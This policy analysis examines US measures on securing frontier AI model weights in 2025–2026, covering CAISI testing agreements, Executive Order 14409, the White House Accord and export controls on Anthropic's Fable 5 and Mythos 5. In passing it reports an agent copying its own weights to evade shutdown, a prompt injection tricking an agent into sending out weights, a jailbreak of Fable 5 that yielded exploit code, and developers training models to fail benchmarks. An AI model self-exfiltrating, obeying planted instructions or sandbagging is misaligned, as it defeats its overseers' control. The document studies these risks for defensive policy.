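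On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

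Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Tests of these versions come closer to showing what a thief could do with the weights. CAISI may therefore have some of the best evidence about which models most need protection.

NIST described the agreements as covering evaluations, research and information-sharing, and said any product improvements would be voluntary. Its announcement mentions no minimum security standard for weights and no inspection of how developers store them. A developer could therefore take part in every evaluation and still keep its weights on poorly protected machines.

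CAISI's position is also rather weak. As of May 2026, Congress had not passed any of the proposals to give it permanent legal standing. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was forced out four days into the job. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

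In November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The reporting arrangement could affect security as well as testing, because a developer may be less willing to admit a weakness to a technical agency if it thinks the details will reach political staff.

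So far the disputes haven't stopped developers from cooperating. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while two lawsuits were under way.

### The promised data-centre standards

NIST published a draft on data-centre security on 27 July 2026, a year after the Action Plan, and took comments until 25 September. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) started from earlier work on securing supercomputers and looked for threats and gaps specific to AI data centres. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes the draft as carrying out the plan's call for standards. However, the draft's recommendations are basic and voluntary for private companies, and NIST intends the draft to "lay the groundwork"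 for later guidelines.

The draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its customers and the model's owner, although most of its discussion of security measures concerns the operator. If a developer rents machines from a cloud company, the cloud company may control the building and the network while the developer decides which employees can open the files containing the weights. A mistake by either company can be enough for a thief to steal them.

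The draft could become binding on some companies later. Mondaq points out that contractors already have to follow NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that the SL5 Task Force used for its own draft. If agencies wrote the new guidelines into contracts in the same way, developers that sell to them might have to comply, though developers without government customers would not.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that, outside classified buildings, existing standards rarely include enough protection against "emanations", the stray signals a spy can use to learn what equipment is doing. It recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI chips and their networks need something different. Companies could do that without waiting for a finished AI standard.

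The administration has gone further for its own systems than for those of developers, who still decide for themselves what minimum security to meet. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered a roadmap within 90 days that should include AI computing facilities with high security requirements. It also ordered a strategy within 120 days to set baseline AI security practices for national security agencies.

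### Sharing threat intelligence with developers

The Action Plan recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where organisations would share information on threats to AI systems. For example, a water company that found tampering in its AI system could warn an electricity company using the same product.

The plan describes this centre as serving critical infrastructure sectors, and it isn't clear that AI developers would count. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a new report recommending that the government give AI that status. CISA would then lead the protection of models and data centres, and the industry would gain access to federal services and tools. Supporters of the designation evidently thought existing arrangements gave developers too little help.

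Kratsios made developers a more direct promise in his April 2026 memorandum on distillation. Asia Times reports that the administration committed to telling American AI companies who was behind large-scale distillation and which tactics they used. The NSA, CISA and the FBI included such information in an advisory in September. It can help developers spot suspicious accounts, but the advisory has little on how to prevent the theft of a weight file.

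Congress was considering penalties for distillers at about the same time. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would require assessments of these attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. Although its title refers to "model theft", the bill targets people who copy models and wouldn't make developers any more secure.

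NSPM-11 ordered partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026, and these come closest to a programme for protecting the weights themselves. But the memorandum doesn't require agencies to name the companies that join or publish what they provide, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the partnerships achieve much.

### Partnership or mandate

The best argument for partnership is that the government knows things developers can't find out for themselves. If the NSA learned that a foreign agency was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software a developer uses for staff logins, it could call the developer, who could switch the software off the same day. A rule written a year earlier could not have mentioned the flaw. CSET made a similar point about the 2024 memorandum.

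Agreements can also be faster than regulation. Commerce had apparently not finalised its reporting rule when Trump cancelled Biden's order, nearly 15 months after it was issued. Fall said the 2026 agreements would help CAISI expand its work "at a critical moment", and NIST says they are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. In a February 2025 speech that the Action Plan quotes, Vice President JD Vance warned more broadly that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies and hold back a promising technology. Security rules could have that effect if a large company can afford the required hardware and a start-up can't.

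Supporters of partnership can also argue that compulsory filings are a security risk. A government database describing how every developer guards its weights would be very useful to a spy, and a confidentiality rule doesn't keep hackers out. But voluntary cooperation creates sensitive records too. CAISI receives access to unreleased models with their safeguards weakened. That access could be more useful to an attacker than a description of a company's security measures.

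Critics such as Feldman, Xiao and Dagher object to leaving security to companies' own judgement, as does *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. Under a partnership, no company has to meet a minimum security standard. A voluntary scheme may also attract the companies that need it least, because a developer with lax security has more to hide and more work to do. A state that wants a frontier model can then target the least secure developer that has one.

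Some of Trump's supporters have also noticed the lack of standards. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) welcomes the White House Accord of September 2026. But its writer, who spent 30 years in regulated industries, could not see what the standards would be and expected that the government or an outside body would eventually have to write some.

Verification is a separate problem, since a developer could promise strong security and fail to provide it. RAND's study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that a working system needs compliance checks and enforcement as well as requirements. The Accord partly addresses this, because its signatories agreed to bring in independent external auditors whose reports go to a board committee. But the audits cover controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity,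 and that stop it from hacking other systems. In the text that RedState reproduces, none of the four commitments is to protect weights against theft. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

The critics are right that partnership can't guarantee that any particular set of weights is secure. But they tend to overlook that a mandate backed by fines gives companies a reason to tell officials less about their security weaknesses. One way to limit this would be for one agency to share intelligence with developers and a different one to inspect or punish them.

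A government could require basic measures, such as keeping weights off laptops, and still work with developers voluntarily on threats that the rules don't cover. The Action Plan leaves some room for this because it recommends that regulators explore, over time, how to use evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems.

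## Covered frontier models: the US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to share their most cyber-capable AI models with the government before other outsiders. A model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't mention model weights, but it calls for security terms when a developer shares a covered model with the government.

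### What prompted the order

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI. It describes several abrupt reversals and months of reported debate, in which some officials worried that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks and others feared that government reviews would stifle innovation.

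According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring, and an early draft would have made vetting mandatory. Trump planned to sign a later version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump himself said he didn't want to impede the country's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Twelve days later he signed a scaled-back version in private.

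### How the final text differs from the draft

Outsiders know the drafts only through leaks and press reports, so any comparison with the final text is incomplete. The main reported change cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Mondaq calls this a compromise between the two factions. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the final text as more industry-friendly than the leaked drafts suggested.

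The shorter review period reduces the lead someone could gain by stealing the weights. Based on UK AISI's estimate of how quickly open-weight models catch up, a thief who copied the weights at the start of a 30-day review would have a lead of five to eight months over those models, compared with seven to ten months for a 90-day review. But the shorter period also gives officials less time to test the model and repair government systems. The Congressional Research Service warns that it may be too short to identify some risks.

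In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", so they end earlier than many accounts suggest. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, describes them as coming before a model's public release. If a developer releases a model to partners two months before releasing it to the public, the government could have access three months before the public does.

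### From benchmark to trusted partners

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to set up the process. They first had to develop a classified way of testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director then consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.

If the NSA tested models on a simulated company network and set the threshold at taking over the network in half of all attempts, a model that succeeded in six of ten would be covered. The amount of computing power used to train it would not matter. This would cover a small model trained on exploit code, which Biden's default computing threshold missed. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

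The order does not specify a test or score. Officials must "maintain" the benchmark, so they can presumably update it as models improve. Ordinary new models may eventually exceed a fixed threshold, but if officials keep raising it, a model could lose its covered status while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

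- ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, which might include a power company that wants to find flaws in its control systems before attackers do. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role to punish companies it is in dispute with. A developer would have reason to worry if its preferred customers had to wait while a competitor's customers got access.

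Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" with mandatory implications, and the government soon used its separate export-control powers to restrict two Anthropic models.

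### What the order means for weights

Two parts of the order could apply to the theft of weights. One is section 1, in which Trump made it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". That would cover weights, but equally a chip design or a model with no hacking ability. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats this concern and doesn't mention weights either.

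Section 3(b)(ii) is more specific and makes the government's access to a covered model subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These terms protect only models with strong cyber capability, because the order covers no others. But the order doesn't say the terms are there because a stolen model could be used in cyberattacks, so the link between cyber capability and security is only implied.

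The order also doesn't specify who has to follow the terms. Most of them make sense mainly as limits on the government. For example, OpenAI doesn't need to promise to keep its own model confidential, but it would want that promise from the NSA. Cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements could apply to either side, because an employee of the developer or of the agency could copy a file. All the terms are most naturally read as conditions on the government's access, which bind the government as recipient. The wording would also allow the framework to bind the developer, if the developer agrees.

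Press reports about the framework suggest the same thing but don't settle the question. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the terms as applying when the government gets access. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Axios doesn't say whose employees these are. If they work for the developer, these measures are close to the access controls in RAND's third security level. If they work for the government, the measures protect the developer from careless or disloyal officials.

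The risk of theft also depends on what "access" means. NSA testers could query a model on the developer's machines without moving the weights, but if the NSA takes a copy to a classified laboratory, a thief has a second place to attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. That is a good reason to bind the government to security requirements, even if the developer's own security is excellent.

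Even on the broadest reading, the terms would protect a model for only part of the time when someone could steal it. Suppose a developer finishes training on 1 March, submits the model on 15 April and gives it to partners on 15 May. The terms would apply only for the 30 days from 15 April to 15 May. In the 45 days before that, and at any time afterwards, the developer could keep the weights on any machine it liked. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release rather than early versions, which makes a long unprotected period before submission more likely.

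The order also seeks wider use of these models. Section 2(c) directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A hospital that uses a model over the internet need not put the weights at risk, but running its own copy would, and the order attaches no security terms to this kind of access.

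### The unpublished framework

CISA acted first on the parts of the order that concern the government's own systems. On 10 June it issued a binding directive on how civilian agencies should prioritise software flaws. Biometric Update calls the directive the clearest enforceable measure to follow the order, but it applies to potential targets of attacks rather than AI developers.

Officials also began seeing new models before the framework was ready. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's release on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

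On 3 August a White House official said the framework was finished by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them the administration would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

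Axios' sources said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. The order, by contrast, covers models based on cyber capability alone. A small model that excels at writing exploits might pass the NSA's benchmark but not count as state of the art under the framework.

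The framework also excludes open models, and expressly doesn't restrict them after release. The exclusion makes sense for models that anyone can already download, but less sense before release. A developer planning to publish a very capable hacking model would still have secret weights until then, and defenders would benefit from a head start.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many developers take part. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results or disclose who participated, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model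 and found the process "productive".

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its commitments. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack other systems;
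2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

None of these commitments mentions weights. The first concerns what a model does under the developer's control, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring detects every hacking attempt by its model without checking whether an employee could copy the weights onto a disk. The accord doesn't require that check, though an auditor might make it anyway because the monitoring would be useless on a stolen copy.

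The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could add weight security at those meetings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. The accord also says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

Companies have since agreed to set up the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The White House said the companies wanted the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

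### Task forces and the October guidance

On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

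El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the released material that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord. The published accounts of the group's task don't mention weights. But Clayton oversees the agencies that track foreign spies, so the group is well placed to consider weight theft if he chooses.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as keeping foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters from compromising American AI. Prosecuting someone who stole weights would fit that description, but the article doesn't mention weights.

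On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance that sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which can take a long series of actions with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the agencies flagged the copying of model weights as a particular concern, because an agent could use a copy to keep running after its operators tried to stop it.

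In this case, the AI system itself would be stealing the weights. The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and routing traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. An agent that is good at hacking is more likely to get past such controls, so the guidance comes fairly close to citing cyber capability as a reason to protect weights.

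Many of the same measures would also slow down a human spy, but the new guidance is mainly about "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If a spy hid a message on a web page that tricked an agent into sending out its weights, the agencies would treat the agent as having followed instructions. The theft would still be a cybersecurity incident, but not an SI control incident.

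| 2026 | Measure | What it means for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Jun | Executive Order 14409 | No mention; security terms apply to covered models shared with the government |
| By 1 Aug | Unpublished framework | Reported terms include secure storage, access limits and logs |
| 29 Sep | White House Accord | No commitment to prevent theft |
| 4 Oct | Super Intelligence Force | No mention in published accounts |
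| 16 Oct | Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Named, because an AI agent might copy them |
| 5 Nov | Justice Department task force | No mention in Engadget's account |

### Whether the rules should be secret

The best argument for keeping the NSA's benchmark secret is that a developer who knew the test tasks could train a model to fail them and so avoid review. Attackers could also learn from the tasks which methods the agency considers effective. Semafor's technology columnist, Reed, adds that the government might gain a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

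It is harder to judge whether the threshold should be secret. Axios reports that it is classified, and that officials will share it only with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If it were public, a spy agency could tell roughly which models are worth stealing, and a developer that disliked reviews could stop improving its model just below the threshold. But a responsible developer needs similar information to plan its security. Buildings and specialised hardware take years to arrange, so a developer that learns a month before release that its model is covered can't do much about either.

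Nobody outside the process can check a secret threshold. Suppose three companies' models score 60, 70 and 80 on the benchmark, and the NSA designates only the one that scored 70. If the scores and the threshold were public, that would be clear evidence of unfair treatment. With both secret, the designated company might suspect that officials were punishing it but couldn't show that they were. Outsiders also couldn't tell if the NSA had set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

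The administration's case for secrecy is weakest for the framework, which isn't classified. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The groups accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but want it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They argue that secrecy favours the largest companies and leaves Congress without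 information it needs to write laws. Federal agencies were already facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework days earlier, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

Secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor reports industry concerns that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a process they know little about. A small developer might then release a dangerous model without learning what security the government would have expected.

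The government could probably publish the security terms without much risk. RAND and the NSA have already published long lists of measures for protecting weights, so a spy would learn little from a general requirement for secure storage and access logs. The government could still withhold the location of the machines and the design of their defences. Publishing the terms would also let developers copy the measures even if they never submit a model.

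Reed suspects the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. That would explain officials' reluctance, but it strengthens the case for letting outside experts help. Those experts now have less public evidence to work with, because the centre formerly called CAISI has stopped publishing its research on AI systems, as the Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

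Some lawmakers want to change who runs the reviews. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its work (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A civilian agency might still need to keep hacking tests secret, but Congress could have members or staff with security clearances inspect the benchmark, the threshold and how the government stores models without revealing the details to attackers.

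## Export controls on weights and on access to models

The June 2026 executive order relies on developers' cooperation, but the government can also restrict AI models through export law, which is binding. It has tried to do so twice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the weights of some advanced models a controlled export, which limited who could hold a copy. In June 2026 Commerce imposed a restriction mainly on use, barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

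### How US export control works

Export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, each with an export control classification number, and specifies which destinations require a licence. A company that wants to send a listed item to one of them applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. BIS can create exceptions for certain buyers. It can also announce a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal.

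Suppose a company in Texas owns controlled designs for a machine. Sending the designs to Germany is an export. If the German recipient sends them on to India, that is a re-export, and if the recipient gives them to another German company, that is an in-country transfer. If the Texas company gives the designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The deemed export rule doesn't apply if the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident.

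A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either. For example, an engineer who studies a machine's designs has received the technology, but a visitor who walks past the finished machine probably hasn't.

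BIS can also act without adding anything to its list, by sending an "is informed" letter that privately tells one company it now needs a licence for particular exports. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that these letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do, according to S&P Global (2026). That makes them fast, but other companies may not learn what the government has decided to control.

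### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before President Biden left office. Much of it limited exports of the chips used to train AI. It also created a classification number, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models.

Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, the same as the default in Biden's 2023 order. It says BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered some closed-weight models trained abroad, because foreign developers often use chips made with American technology. A developer in Dubai that trained a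 model on such chips could have needed American permission to send the weights to Egypt.

Open-weight models were exempt, so a developer that couldn't get a licence to share its weights with one company in Brazil could still give that company access by publishing them for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the exemption to the difficulty of containing weights once they are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

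National Law Review lists 18 lower-risk countries, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, that were eligible for much more favourable treatment from BIS. BIS also updated its scheme for approving individual data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) says that the rule set security requirements for storing advanced AI chips. A foreign data centre would need such chips to run a frontier model, so these requirements would probably have applied at most sites that held controlled weights.

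Storage requirements matter because a licence requirement does little to prevent theft. A spy can copy weights from a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence. The licence requirement reduces the number of places from which weights can be stolen, but only good security protects the remaining copies.

The official summary says the controls were necessary to protect "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" but doesn't name cyberattacks or any other specific danger. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes the aim as making it harder for adversaries to develop advanced models. Whether 4E091 covered a model didn't depend on the model's hacking ability.

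### Why the rule was withdrawn, and what is left of it

President Trump's Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". The Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce it. According to the bureau, companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, which took them to 15 May, so the government dropped the control on weights two days before any developer had to follow it.

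It is less clear whether 4E091 still formally exists. BIS promised to publish a notice of repeal and, later, a replacement rule. It put the repeal on its regulatory agenda (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but an agenda entry shows only that officials planned it. Reddie, writing in June 2026, described the requirement as "currently not enforced", while Harvard Law Review described the rule as rescinded.

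Either way, developers don't need a licence under 4E091 in practice. But if the classification number is still in the regulations, a future administration might be able to start enforcing it without writing a new rule.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

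After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

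The restriction ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

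### What the government gave as its reason

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Harvard Law Review points out that he didn't explain what those users might do with them.

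The cyber reason appears mostly in sources other than the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter followed a warning that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. The law firm thinks these reported abilities give the concern about foreign spies some factual basis. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) also reports that the government blamed a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 capabilities like Mythos's.

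Anthropic disputed this. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In NTIA's terms, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it used, so others could check at least part of it.

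The government could still reasonably have worried that a minor bypass three days after release was an early sign of a much more serious jailbreak. Fable 5 depends on safeguards to keep users away from abilities that the underlying model has. Anthropic said nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, but it expects that someone eventually will.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible reason for the decision. According to one report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Kessler told Congress only that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

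Commerce's directive restricted lawful access, apparently in large part because of cyber capability. None of these accounts suggests that Commerce was worried about someone stealing the weights.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence service of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner.

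The larger legal problem is that customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, never its weights, code or architecture. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers think BIS doesn't have that power yet.

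Commerce's best argument is distillation. If customers can collect enough answers to reproduce much of the model, access starts to look like a slow way of transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that a court would accept this argument, because export law already deals with a similar case. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export.

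Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some individual answers are controlled technology, such as an explanation of how to build an item on the control list. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models as a whole and didn't identify any such items.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Four members of Congress had already written to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that Commerce relies on CAISI for its assessments of frontier models, but no public test results explain why these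 two models needed a licence and others didn't.

### The terms on which the restriction ended

When Lutnick withdrew the requirement, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks associated with its models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The Straits Times quotes him in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

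Anthropic also trained a new Fable 5 classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time. With it, Fable 5 also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When a user triggers the classifier, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also offered to help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry. Both the phrase "security risks" and a security standard could cover theft, but neither the quoted part of Lutnick's letter nor Anthropic's list of promises mentions guarding weights.

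Some limits on access remained after the licence requirement ended. In July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to expand access. OpenAI accepted a similar limit on GPT-5.6 at the government's request, apparently without an export order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order, so other developers have reason to comply with future requests.

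### Three cases: an engineer, a customer and a data centre

The practical difference between controlling weights and controlling access is easiest to see in specific cases.

| Who is involved | If the government controls weights | If it controls access, as in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at a US developer | The developer probably needs a licence before the engineer can open the weight files | The engineer can't use the model at all without a licence |
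| A foreign customer of a hosted model | No change, because the weights stay with the developer | The customer loses the model |
| A foreign data centre that holds a copy | The developer needs a licence and has to meet any storage conditions | The developer needs a licence, but the directive sets no storage conditions |

A foreign engineer at a model developer might work with both the weights and the finished model. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so a weights control would normally cover this engineer unless officials wrote an exception. But nationality is a poor guide to who might steal a model, because a criminal gang could bribe an American engineer just as easily. Two-person approval and software that limits copying protect against theft by either engineer, and the developer doesn't need to know anyone's nationality to use them.

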